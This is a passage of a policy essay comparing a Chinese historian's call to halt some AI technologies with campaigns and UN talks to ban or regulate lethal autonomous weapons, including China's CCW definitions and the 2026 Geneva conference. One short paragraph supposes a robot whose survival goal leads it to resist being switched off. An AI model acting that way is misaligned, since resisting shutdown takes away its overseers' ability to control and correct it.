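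Laws on cloning work partly because they forbid an act that a court can establish. Britain's 2001 law, for example, made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilization. With consciousness, a court would have nothing comparable to look for. In the text that Wenhui Bao published on 19 July, Wei answered a question from the audience by calling consciousness one of four unsolved basic problems of science, along with the composition of matter, the origin of the universe and the evolution of life. He said it was hard to say how consciousness is physically realized. A legislator who took up Wei's proposal would be forbidding something that Wei could not explain how to build or, presumably, how to detect.

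The danger may also lie in a machine's goals rather than in consciousness. In the same session Lin imagined a conscious robot with the goal of keeping its own body alive, which would do its utmost to survive. That effort would come mostly from the goal, so a machine with the same goal and no inner life could resist being switched off just as strongly.

The limit would do almost nothing to restrict weapons. It would permit the Harpy, automatic guns on ships, programs that list targets, and the machines that Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect to replace soldiers. A limit based on human control would at least apply to such weapons. Professor Meng Xiangqing, who led a Chinese military delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue in May 2026, took that approach when he opposed lethal intelligent weapons that people cannot control, as Guo Yuandan and Su Yaxuan (2026) reported in *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展*.

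Lin's warning shows another reason why cloning is a poor model. A country that bans human cloning does not expect to lose a war because its neighbour allows it.

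## How Jiang's position compares with the campaigns for a ban

No country wants to give up a weapon that its neighbour keeps, so campaigners against autonomous weapons want all countries to give them up together. They ask for less than Jiang did when he spoke of stopping technologies at the source, because they would ban one kind of weapon and leave the rest of AI alone. They are also stricter, because Jiang could imagine China building military AI as an unwelcome necessity and they make no such allowance for any country.

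### What the campaigners ask for

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, started in London in April 2013. It originally demanded a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The coalition, now named Stop Killer Robots, calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force" on the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for much the same two bans.

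The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including about 4,500 researchers in AI and robotics. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and a ban limited to "offensive" weapons could still allow a ship's automatic gun.

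The institute followed this with a pledge on 18 July 2018. About 2,400 people and 160 organizations had signed it by that day. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, and asked governments to pass laws against these weapons.

Jiang may or may not be among the thousands who signed the letter, so he resembles the campaigners only in his arguments. His warnings do not come from theirs, since he was already warning about AI in April 2015, three months before the letter came out.

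### A weapon or a whole technology

| | What it would stop | Whom it would bind | May a state build while rivals do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Xiaoyuan, 2017 | Some technologies, which he did not name | He did not say | Apparently yes, as a necessity |
| Open letter, 2015 | Offensive autonomous weapons | States, through a ban | No |
| Pledge, 2018 | Lethal autonomous weapons | The people and organizations that signed | The signatories would not help |
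| Stop Killer Robots, 2026 | Weapons that target people or escape human control | States that join a treaty | No |

Many signatories of the 2015 letter build AI for a living and wanted to protect their field as well as civilians. They feared that AI weapons would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons and then went on with their research. Jiang was not trying to protect the field. He worried more about mass unemployment and machines that surpass their makers, and a treaty that got rid of killer robots but let AI research continue would address neither.

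The campaigners' narrower target is easier to defend, because Lin's picture of a country that has given up science doesn't apply to a letter about armed quadcopters. But it also leaves out a lot of military AI. The Gospel would probably remain legal under the letter and the pledge, since an officer makes the final decision, while Jiang's loose phrase "AI for military uses" covers it.

The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to Jiang. In March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Jiang had also argued for stopping at the source, but he did not name a specific technology or a condition for lifting the ban.

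### Building while others build

The letter's signatories agreed with Lin about how a race starts. If any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, they wrote, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They saw this kind of rivalry as a reason for nobody to begin, while Lin saw it as a reason for China to keep up. Their advice depended on a ban coming first. In 2015 they expected such weapons to become feasible within years, which left a little time for one. Two years later Jiang thought the Americans had already begun. The signatories gave no advice on what a rival should do in that case, a question Jiang at least tried to answer.

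The pledge avoids the problem because its signatories refuse to take part, whatever anyone else does. That is admirable, but it may change little if others will do the work. The US government dropped Anthropic's products because of the company's two limits.

DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, also signed the pledge. In February 2025 its parent company, Google, dropped a separate promise not to develop AI for weapons. This did not break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI, a reason close to Lin's.

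### China's official line

The Chinese government supports a ban in principle but defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that the ban might affect very few weapons. Its diplomats argue for this ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. In December 2016, seven months before the Shanghai debate, China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons and offered the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model. In April 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

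That month the Chinese delegation also submitted a paper listing five basic features of the weapons it had in mind:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and develops in ways that people did not expect.

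The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features. The Harpy doesn't have them all, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, since it might attack the army's own troops and nobody could stop it. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so the fourth feature adds little. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described China's approach in 2018 as strategic ambiguity.

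In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with such features "unacceptable" and distinguished them from "acceptable" ones that people control and can stop. It has said it would support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe, which in its view requires states to agree first on what they are banning. Settling the definition first is reasonable, but it also lets any government that dislikes the agreement delay it by disputing the definition.

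Chinese officials' statements in 2026 are consistent with this position. The defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for human control in March, and Professor Meng Xiangqing did so in May. Both calls sound like the campaigners' demand, but Meng opposed only weapons that people cannot control. An army could accept Meng's position and still field a drone that picks its own targets, as long as someone could recall the drone.

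Jiang Bin, the Fudan researcher Jiang Tianjiao and, in 2017, the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan all pointed to the Americans. Jiang Xiaoyuan does not speak for the government, but in this respect he is closer to its spokesmen than to the campaigners, whose treaty would apply the same rules to the Chinese and American armies.

Jiang Xiaoyuan and the Chinese government differ most over development. He wanted to prevent the development of some technologies, whereas China's 2018 position lets states develop a weapon that they would then promise not to use. But if he recalled the "two bombs, one satellite" program because he thought China should build the weapon while campaigning against it, his position was quite close to the government's.

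A ban on use alone has some merit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. In the Second World War, the main powers kept large stocks but mostly did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the treaty did, though, and that fear worked because gas was easy to recognize. After a drone strike, investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

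### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

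On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) described the experts' September report as heavily watered down.

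Most governments say they want to go further. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for negotiations on "an instrument" on these weapons. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China was not among the five opponents, and it had abstained in 2023, when the committee first voted on such a resolution.

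The previous year's committee vote, on 6 November 2025, was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These resolutions put pressure on governments but are not legally binding.

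The votes also overstate support for a treaty, because "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Edwards reported that the campaign counts 130 countries in favour of legally binding rules. The CCW has fewer members than that, so some of these countries have no vote there. Halfway through the November conference the number was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

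The American government has meanwhile become more hostile to rules of this kind. In 2024 it voted for a separate UN resolution on military AI, and the next year it voted against a similar one. It explained the second vote by saying that the text might lead to centralized global control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Jiang would probably see such control as the purpose of these rules.

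The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference to decide what the experts should do next. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol to be ready by 2028. A clear majority supported the idea early in the week. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak.

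Løvold describes how the veto worked on the last night. The majority first stopped insisting on a protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiations and for "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028.

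Reports of the same result differ a good deal in tone. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quoted the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, who expected the talks to settle which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) was much gloomier. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quoted a diplomat from a country that wants new laws, who called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

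The diplomat's view seems about right. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, since a UN committee that Russia itself proposed in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty five years later. Unlike the Geneva talks, however, that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could put disputed points to a vote.

Løvold does not mention China in the account of that night. Whatever its diplomats did, China could support a binding agreement with little risk as long as Russia and the United States were sure to block one.

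Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the countries most committed to a treaty were increasingly prepared to negotiate one elsewhere. Norway did this in 2007, after the CCW failed to ban cluster bombs. It gathered willing governments, and they agreed on a treaty the following year. Canada had led a similar effort in the 1990s, which produced a treaty banning landmines. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

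Lin's objection applies to any such treaty on autonomous weapons, because the countries with the most advanced military AI could decline to join. The landmine ban gives some support to both sides. The United States never joined it but hardly used such mines for three decades after 1991, so a treaty may influence countries that reject it. But in 2024 the United States supplied them to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the ban because they judged that they needed a weapon Russia still had.

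### What the United States and China agreed

A deal between the US and China would address the rivalry that Jiang described more directly. In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for a pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare (Carol Yang, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks recorded this, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that is a broader and vaguer aim (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race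 has a new front*, December 2026).

The two governments have put something more precise in writing before. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the statement. Both countries already left that one decision to people, so neither had to change what it did. The understanding that Bessent described would cover far more decisions, including many that armies are now trying to speed up with AI.

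It could still require very little. "Involved" might mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person gave the order to launch, and even a Harpy would meet the second standard.
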